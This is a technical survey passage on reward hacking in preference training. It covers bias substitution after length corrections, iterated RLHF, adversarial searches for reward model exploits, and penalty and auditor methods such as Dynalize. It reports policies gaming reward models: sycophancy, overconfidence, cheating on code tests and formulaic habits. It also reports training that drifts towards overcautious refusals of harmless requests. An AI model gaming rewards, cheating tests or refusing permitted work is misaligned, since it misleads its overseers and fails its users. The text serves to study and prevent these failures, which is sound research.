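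Using several rewriters makes accidental changes more likely to cancel out, as in the example, but only if the rewriters tend to make different ones. More precise editing also helps. He et al. have one language model quote the words that carry the feature before another edits them. On a ten-point scale for how minimal the edits were, GPT-5 mini's average rating rose from 7.97 to 9.32 for removing a feature and from 9.38 to 9.60 for adding one.

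Smaller corrections prevent overshooting. In the example, a step size of 0.75 would bring the weight on spacing almost exactly to zero, though politeness would still fall to 0.30. Adv-RM worked best with about 1,000 added pairs, and edits also have a best strength, which has to be found separately for each reward model. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for "high", "medium" or "low" stated confidence and whether it had picked the right answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, then fell to 0.01 at 1.5. For the AllenAI model, it peaked at 0.33 with α at 0.5, but at full strength it was 0.10, below its starting value of 0.27.

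## How removing one bias can strengthen another

A corrected reward model can pass every test on existing responses and still train a worse policy. For instance, a length penalty can make a policy's answers shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania demonstrate this kind of failure, known as bias substitution, in an experiment and prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule it out.

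### Why correcting length can raise confidence

Suppose a reward model gives one point each for length, confidence and accuracy, although only accuracy matters. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average in the reference model's responses. In those responses, longer answers hedge more, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. They also contain more correct information, so length has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the features are normally distributed, the optimal policy's average for feature j is:

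average of j = (1/β) × sum over every feature k of (reward for k × correlation between j and k)

With β at 1, removing the reward for length has the following effects:

| Average in the policy's responses | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The correction shortens the answers as intended, but confidence doubles and accuracy falls, even though the rewards for confidence and accuracy have not changed. The reward for length had been holding confidence down, because longer answers hedge more, and it had been raising accuracy indirectly. Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. In this example, the existing reward for confidence has more effect because the reward for length no longer offsets it.

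Real responses have correlations of this kind, though their direction varies. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked if they were at fault. Reddit users had blamed the poster in every case. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. The models' separate one-word verdicts showed no reliable link with response length. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Beigi and others in which training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity increased both. A developer therefore can't assume that shortening responses will always change sycophancy in the same direction.

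### A similar effect in image classifiers

Li, Evtimov and colleagues documented a similar effect in 2023 in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In UrbanCars, one of their datasets, a car's type usually goes with both the background and another object in the picture, so classifiers can use either as a shortcut. When the researchers corrected for one labelled shortcut, classifiers relied more on the other, although they did get better on images where neither shortcut worked.

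Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both results with a model in which a classifier adds up the evidence from each feature. Suppose the car itself contributes 1 towards the right answer. The background contributes 1.5 and the object 1, with a minus sign when they are misleading. The classifier is right if the total is above zero:

| Image | Using both shortcuts | After removing the object shortcut |
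|---|---|---|
| Background misleads, object helps | 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 (right) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| Both mislead | 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 (wrong) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |

The object had been offsetting the effect of the misleading background, much as the reward for length had been limiting confidence. In simulations, this rule correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy.

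Alavi also proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst group of images never falls as developers remove more shortcuts. They don't have to remove them all, because the classifier gets every group right once the car itself outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. This result doesn't carry over to policies. Alavi assumes that the shortcuts vary independently for a given type of car. A classifier also has no influence over the images it is given, whereas a policy writes new responses after every correction. In the example with length, the policy's average accuracy fell.

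### Classifying the outcome of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policy for the corrected reward model with the optimal policy for the original one. They classify the correction by the change in true reward and by whether the average of any other spurious feature has changed:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other spurious feature changed |
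|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length example is a case of harmful substitution. A contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a full success, because quality improves while another bias changes unnoticed. Because no two averages are exactly equal in real data, Lamparth and colleagues count only changes larger than the margin of error.

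The definition counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that made flattery rarer and left quality the same would be classed as neutral substitution, although most developers would be pleased with the result. Under the definition, a feature that carries some real information about quality doesn't count as spurious, so the table leaves out the change even if such a feature becomes far too common.

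Overcorrection happens either because the correction is too strong or because the feature it removes carried useful information. To find out which, developers can train policies with the correction at several lower strengths. If one of these policies beats the policy trained on the original reward model, the correction was too strong. If none does, weakening it will not help. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that, for policies trained on maths problems, the strength of the length correction determined whether responses became longer or shorter.

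The outcome can also depend on the responses that developers use to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward model whose score varies nonlinearly with length, so its apparent preference for length depends on how long the sampled responses are. With responses of average length, the estimated reward for length was 1.0, and subtracting it lowered the true reward. With much shorter responses, the estimate was −1.4. Subtracting this negative estimate rewarded length more, which raised the true reward because longer responses tended to be better in that simulation.

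### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as the one in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward of every response in the set.

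Formally, let μ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the test set, r the original reward model, r′ the corrected one, R the true reward and Φ the list of measured features. For any fixed β, there are four reference policies for which:

- every score calculated from the joint distribution of r, r′, R and Φ under μ takes the same value in all four cases
- the optimal policies for r′ fall into four different classes: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection

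The proof uses the same kind of reward model as the example with length. In the test set, length, confidence and accuracy are independent. The four reference policies differ only in how these features are correlated in their own responses. Removing the reward for length changes the policy's average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and its average accuracy by −1/β times the correlation between length and accuracy. With β at 1:

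| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, both reward models and the true reward are identical in every row, so any score based on them must be identical too. (The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall in the middle two rows. Reversing the sign gives a more natural case of substitution and leaves the argument intact.)

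The proof applies only when the test responses come from a different distribution than the reference policy's responses, as is normal for public benchmarks. If the test set consists of the reference policy's own responses and β is known, developers can weight each response in proportion to e^(score/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which is common in reward hacking.

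Many benchmarks also miss changes in the scale of the scores, because they measure only which response scores higher. A correction that halved every score would leave all the rankings unchanged, but the policy would behave as if β had doubled and stay closer to the reference model. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation before and after a correction.

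Benchmarks are still useful despite the theorem. In experiments cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and others trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked, and of 0.61 with the results of policy training. A benchmark score is therefore a fair guide to which reward model is better overall, but it can't show that a particular correction succeeded.

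### Testing the policy's own responses

Developers can, however, identify the outcome if they also test the responses of the two optimised policies, one trained before the correction and one after. They need the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature in both sets of responses, and can then look up the outcome in the table. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these averages. The averages are hard to measure in practice, since nobody has direct access to the true reward and somebody has to list the spurious features.

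Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If a policy became more confident on half its responses and less confident on the other half by the same amount, its average confidence would stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it minor for the best-known biases.

The recommended practice is to use the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or brief policy training. Developers should repeat this with at least two reference policies from different model families, because the theorem shows that the outcome can depend on the reference policy. They should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. The same approach works for DPO and similar methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, because it needs only responses from before and after the correction.

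### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in a real policy, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found the triple-space bias. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

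reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting with different random seeds. With λ at 8, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points. The table compares the averages with the model before this training:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
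| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

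The strongest penalty shortened responses by 17% compared with no penalty. Accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by four points and became less predictive of which answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy gave up a right answer, showed no clear trend.

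The evidence that the length penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that the policy switched to exploiting a reward model preference for confidence. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04, so the policy became more overconfident mostly by getting more answers wrong. Lamparth and colleagues also measured confidence by asking factual questions and requesting a probability, whereas the training prompts were general requests. They did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained policies' responses, but they expect that it did, because other studies have found that reward models favour confident wording and a length penalty discourages hedging.

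The size of the harm is also uncertain. With only four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The milder penalty shortened responses by 16 tokens, and its effects on confidence and accuracy had borderline statistical significance. The experiment used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

A similar penalty had a different side effect in a study by Miao and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues illustrated the refusals with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty. If the pattern is real, a developer who had learned from one study to watch for overconfidence would have missed the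 overcautious refusals in the other.

### Two published length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections on five reward models. A calibration method that Huang and others published in 2025 fits a curve to the relation between length and score across a large set of responses, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Fein and colleagues' projection method removes a direction from the reward model's internal state. Three of the five people who wrote *Reward Bias Substitution* also worked on the projection method, and the team used the calibration at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model.

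A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. On general prompts from AlpacaEval, calibration lowered the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses together, but raised it slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

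The two figures can differ because response lengths and scores vary from prompt to prompt. For example, requests for essays might get long responses and low scores, while the longer responses to any one request score higher than the shorter ones. These two trends can cancel out when all the responses are combined, in which case the calibration corrects nothing.

The table shows the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval and how often a judge preferred the response picked by the corrected reward model to the one picked by the original, after adjusting for length:

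| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, projection | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
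| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The calibration reversed the length preference of all three Skywork models, and two reward models then picked significantly worse responses. On grade-school maths, it also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. The projection brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the choices of four reward models, but made the AllenAI model's choices worse than the calibration did.

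Even the within-prompt correlation was a poor guide to the win rate. The AllenAI model had the lowest win rate in the table even though the projection removed most of its length preference, while the smallest Skywork model's win rate rose even though the calibration gave it a strong preference for short responses. The win rates are also imperfect, because adjusting for length doesn't fully remove its effect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which one model's length-corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when it was asked for responses of different lengths. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than that range.

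The experiment measured only one spurious feature, length, so when a correction made the choices worse, the results cannot show whether the cause was overcorrection or substitution.

### What published methods report

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training, including several covered earlier, such as Crome, RRM and the weak-model method of Shen and colleagues. None of the papers reported enough evidence to establish that its method had succeeded. For five methods, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for the calibration and projection methods comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. The papers on another 12 reported better policies but did not track a full set of other spurious features. Those on the remaining 13 either did not measure the method's effect on policy quality or did not separate it from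 the effects of other changes.

The standard is new and demanding, and the 12 methods that improved policies may well have succeeded. But a correction could plausibly affect the features their evaluations omitted. None of the surveyed evaluations measured confidence in the policy's own responses, although many of the methods target length. Crome's developers were among the few who tracked anything besides quality, reporting both length and refusals. Best-of-N selection with Crome led to refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than selection with the ordinary reward model.

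Two methods show why the omissions matter. Singhal and others balanced the training data so that longer responses no longer won more often. On one dataset, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The patterning method reweights preference pairs to reduce style bias. On the Easy split of one set of safety prompts, the reward model's accuracy fell by 44 points. The new weights had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful response beat a short refusal, so the reward model shifted towards preferring refusals of harmless requests. The available results don't show whether this was an overcorrection for length or a new bias towards refusals.

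### Features that nobody is tracking

Tracking other features brings back the original problem for unnamed biases, because developers have to list the features first. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the features measured, even when a method corrects several biases at once. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcuts across machine learning, similarly warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, which the usual evaluations don't check for.

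Developers misclassify the outcome of a correction when the feature it changed is missing from the list they measure. If a length correction made a policy mention goblins and lowered the quality of its answers, developers who were not counting goblins would call it an overcorrection, and might weaken it without looking for the new bias. If quality rose, they would call the correction a success. In both cases they would be right about whether quality had risen or fallen, so detecting harm requires a good measure of quality on the policy's own responses. Developers need the list of features mainly to explain the harm and to find biases that have not yet lowered quality.

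Measures of quality can also be incomplete. A developer who had checked the penalised Llama policies only on MMLU would have seen steady accuracy and missed the large drop on TriviaQA.

Developers can check for changes in features they haven't listed by calculating the KL divergence between the policies trained before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues suggest reporting it when neither quality nor any listed feature has changed. If it is zero, the correction had no effect on the policy, but if it is clearly above zero, the policy changed in a way the other measurements missed. Developers could then look for the difference by comparing how often each word appears in the two policies' responses, which would probably reveal a change in mentions of goblins, or by having a language model describe how the responses differ.

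An automated search can also suggest features to track, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. Its findings come from a fixed set of responses, so developers would still have to measure each feature in the optimised policy's responses. The search can leave out the feature that matters. Wang and colleagues' search covered the same Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues later used for the length penalty, but none of the ten biases it confirmed was a preference for stated confidence. A developer who tracked only those ten would have missed the rise in confidence.

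## Whether repeated rounds converge or chase the latest exploit

If correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another, developers can search again, correct that bias too and retrain. Whether repeating this process eventually removes every exploit depends on how many there are, how much each correction removes and whether later corrections undo earlier ones.

### The loop as a game

Game theory can define convergence precisely if the loop is treated as a game between a searcher that chooses responses and a trainer that chooses a reward model. The searcher's payoff is how far the reward model overrates the responses compared with the judge, and the trainer loses the same amount. The loop has converged when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium can still contain exploits if removing them would open up worse ones.

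The double oracle algorithm provably reaches an equilibrium. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) credits it to McMahan and others in 2003. Each player keeps a growing list of strategies. In every round, the algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists, then adds each player's best reply from the full game. It stops when neither reply is new.

Double oracle must eventually stop because each round adds a strategy from a finite set, as *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) explains. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 different 200-token responses, so this guarantee has little practical value. In the worst case, the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds, although *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that it often ends early.

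*Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that in a finite game, replies within ε of the best still lead to an equilibrium within ε. Developers can't easily use this result either, because they don't know how close a search came to finding the worst exploit.

Fictitious play is a simpler procedure in which each player makes the best reply to the other's average past behaviour. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that play can cycle forever in a game outside that class. Ordinary policy training is also outside it, because it rewards any high score, deserved or not.

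An example with length shows why it matters that fictitious play averages over the past. Let x be a response's length, in standard deviations from the reference model's average, and suppose that true quality is x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 1. The reward model can only give length a single weight. Fitted to responses with an average length of m, it gives length a weight of 1 − m. The optimal policy then has an average length of (1 − m)/β. With β at 0.5, the policy's average length changes as follows:

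| Round | Reward model trained on the newest responses only | Reward model trained on pairs from every round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −10 | 0.67 |

If the reward model is trained on only the newest data, it learns from the policy's long answers to penalise length. The policy then gives curt answers, from which the reward model learns to reward length, and the swings grow. Pooling the pairs from all the rounds averages their weights, and the policy settles. A stronger KL penalty, with β above 1, would also stop the swings from growing. Something like the first swing has happened in practice, when developers who removed the preference for long answers ended up with reward models that preferred short ones.

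### How quickly exploits shrink

A loop can be slow even if it never undoes its own work. Suppose the k-th best exploit pays 1/k as much as the best one, and each round removes the best exploit left. After 10 rounds, the best remaining exploit still pays 1/11, or 9%, of the original best. Bringing it down to 1% takes 99 rounds. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Payoff of the k-th exploit | Exploits removed per round | Best left after 10 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 1% |
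|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 1 | 9.1% | 99 |
| 1/k | 10 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Half the payoff of the one before | 1 | 0.1% | 7 |

The middle row represents a correction that generalises. For example, correcting the bias for triple spaces might also remove the reward for other odd spacing. If each correction instead strengthened another bias to the level of the one it removed, the reward from the best exploit would never fall.

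In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the size of an exploit to judge whether a repair has helped. They studied rubrics rather than a learned reward model. Each rubric is a weighted list of criteria that a language model writes for a task. An adversary writes a useless answer that meets as many criteria as possible, and the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The adversary wins unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher. When it wins, the method repairs the rubric and attacks again, for at most two rounds.

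The method keeps a repair only if the new exploit has a smaller lead over the honest answer than the old one. A count of successful attacks would miss this improvement when the adversary still wins. Tasks go into the training data even if the adversary wins after the last repair. Adding the adversary raised the trained policy's score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extended a loop of this kind from 10 rounds to 100, using simulated rule systems such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. The best scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but left the underlying mechanism in place.

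### Writing penalties while the policy trains

Developers don't have to wait until a policy has finished training to correct its reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe Dynalize, developed at the healthcare company Sword Health with academic partners. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score:

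training reward = reward model's score − λ × number of active penalties the response triggers

The weight λ was 0.5, so each penalty subtracted 0.5 from the score. Suppose one counselling reply scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties, while another scores 0.9 and triggers none. Their rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, so training favours the second. Because the deduction is fixed, a pattern that raises the score by more than 0.5 can still increase the reward.

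A language model, GLM 5.2, writes the penalties. Every five training steps, it receives 32 recent responses (two for each of 16 prompts), their scores, and whether each scored above or below average for its prompt. It looks for bad habits in the above-average responses, which training is about to reinforce. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and another check discards it if an existing penalty already covers it. Each proposal step adds at most one penalty.

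The active penalties form a buffer. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every training response against the whole buffer in one pass. A penalty leaves the buffer when no sampled response triggers it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so policy training doesn't pause.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and writing short stories. Each step used 512 responses. They measured quality with outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (on a scale of 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for creative writing (0 to 100):

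| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have given about two thirds of Dynalize's late advantage in counselling and 60% in writing, though developers would have needed the benchmark to know when to stop.

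GLM 5.2 also judged the benchmark responses, which could have favoured a policy trained on GLM 5.2's penalties. Dynalize's late advantage in counselling was 0.45 with GLM 5.2 as judge, and 0.46 and 0.64 when two other models judged the same conversations. About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers using natural language and avoiding formulaic replies.

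Many of the patterns would be harmless if they were rare. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties for counselling. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies from the unpenalised policy triggered at least one of them, and the average reply triggered more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

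Rare patterns disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate. In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length entered the buffer at step 25, dropped out, and had to be added again at step 45. Letting unused penalties expire keeps the buffer small but also allows old exploits to return.

Baldo and colleagues then trained a policy on whole conversations, with up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input now showed when the policy kept repeating itself, but the policy still hacked the reward, partly with the same patterns. Dynalize again prevented most of the decline.

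### Retraining on the exploits that Dynalize found

Dynalize produces a list of exploits and many examples of each, which is what developers need to retrain a reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried retraining one for counselling. Each new training pair had a chosen reply that triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter according to the original reward model, and a rejected reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

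The reward model's test accuracy rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Baldo and colleagues then trained a new policy on the retrained reward model, and this policy also hacked the reward. Its reward score kept rising while its MindEval result rose and then fell. Adding Dynalize to the retrained model again improved the results.

Baldo and colleagues report that the new exploits were mostly different from the old ones, but their published lists overlap considerably. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both under the same title. Both lists also include long restatements before a question, questions that offer a menu of answers, and unrequested explanations of the clinical reasoning. Retraining seems to have left some of the targeted exploits at least partly in place.

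Other exploits were new, such as ending a conversation with only "Night." or "Talk soon." Most of the original penalties were for saying too much, so the added pairs may have taught the reward model to overvalue brevity.

How the pairs were built may partly explain this. The chosen replies already had high scores, so the original reward model probably ranked many of the pairs correctly, leaving little for the Bradley-Terry loss to correct. Choosing high-scoring replies could also reinforce biases missing from the list. For example, if the reward model overrated praise, the chosen replies would tend to contain more praise than the rejected ones. The retrained model's exploits did include praising clients' observations as "really useful".

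Baldo and colleagues didn't use counterfactual pairs to test whether the retrained model still rewarded each old exploit. Their experiment is good evidence that one round of retraining with pairs built this way didn't prevent reward hacking. It can't show that the loop would never converge, because they ran only one round.

### Why a failed search proves little

A reward model could easily pass Adv-RM's test and fail the one Baldo and colleagues ran, although the two results seem opposite because Adv-RM's attacks stopped working after two rounds. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether the same attack method still worked. That method searches only for responses that a comparison model scores very low, and it had a limited training budget. Baldo and colleagues trained a fresh policy, which could use anything that raised its score, including habits like stacked questions that would hardly make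 a response look terrible.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B with several defences, including Adv-RM. The starting model was sycophantic in 34.1% of tests. Training with an ordinary reward model raised this to 67.6%, while training with Adv-RM raised it to 47.6%. Adv-RM therefore prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy, but the rest remained.

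Research on image classifiers shows that a failed attack can be weak evidence that a defence works. These attacks make small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attackers use to choose the changes. They adapted their attacks and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose developers had tried to test them against adapted attacks.

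A search for reward model exploits can fail even when exploits remain. If retraining removes the ones that an attack policy finds easily, the policy may get no signal pointing towards the rest. A different starting policy, or one trained on examples of the remaining exploits, might find them quickly.

The same thing happens in software security. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that after a repair had stopped the original exploit, at least one other tested exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. In one case, the attacking AI agent read the repaired code before a new attack succeeded.

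### Reward models retrained over several rounds

In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect preferences on the newest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train another policy. Any exploits the policy has learned enter the new data without a separate search for them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement, so they could measure true quality exactly.

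In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. The gap between the reward model's score and true quality narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and every method still showed some overoptimisation.

Training on the preference data from all the rounds worked better than using only the newest data, as in the length example. It also worked better than sampling a fixed amount from every round, so more data was probably part of the reason. Using only the newest data still improved on a single round, without the wild swings of the example. Starting each policy from the original model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimisation.

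The experiment was a favourable test in one respect, because the model that labelled the pairs also defined true quality. The measurements therefore couldn't detect any bias in the labels.

Collecting pairs from the policy's own responses can also teach the reward model a bias that the judge doesn't have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better responses tended to mention "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of pairs with similar content. But because the policy's better responses tended to contain the keyword, in 41% of preference pairs the chosen response mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. The reward model learned to favour the keyword, and policy training raised the share of responses containing it from 19%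 to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues also tested iterated RLHF and several specialised reward models as remedies. None fully solved the problem without lowering response quality.

Retraining can also make an exploit worse, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They point out that each response affects the policy's reward in two ways, through its current score and through its influence on the retrained reward model:

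effective reward = current score + expected effect on future scores

Ordinary policy training ignores the second term. Gauthier and colleagues show that including it would steer the policy away from responses that the reward model overrates. Without it, the policy can keep exploiting a fault in the reward model while the resulting data reinforces that fault. In their small experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, as with the single weight for length in the earlier example.

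The proof assumes that the reward model's training loss has a single minimum, which is generally false for large neural networks. However, in tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a penalty that approximates the missing term produced better responses than ordinary iterated RLHF.

Production data suggests new rounds can keep bringing new problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models that developers retrained as each batch of preference data arrived. Between September and December 2024, accuracy on static chat data from all the batches combined rose from 65.2% to 74.6%. On later batches the models had not yet trained on, accuracy was only about 55 to 60%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training on those same batches. These figures don't measure exploits directly, and pairs may also become harder to judge as the policies improve.

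### Retraining compared with correcting the reward during training

Beigi and colleagues compare retraining with a correction applied during policy training, using the same exploits for both. They first train a policy called the Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train an Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker gets a higher reward if it avoids detection. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's current responses and on stored examples it previously missed. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a form of fictitious play.

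They then freeze the Auditor and use it to reduce the reward while an ordinary policy trains:

gated reward = reward model's score × (probability that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ at 2, a response with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. For comparison, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses and trained another policy on it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

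| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Response length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the Auditor helped more. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor doesn't change during policy training either, so its advantage can't come from adapting to the new policy. Part of the advantage may come from more rounds of training, since the Auditor was trained against a changing Hacker and the reward model was retrained only once.

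Dynalize adapts during policy training. Developers can read each penalty and remove any they disagree with, which matters because a language model decides what counts as a flaw. One of the counselling penalties applies to offering a client a choice between two directions, which some clients might welcome. Dynalize also saves computing time by not restarting the policy, whereas each round of Adv-RM takes as much as ordinary training.

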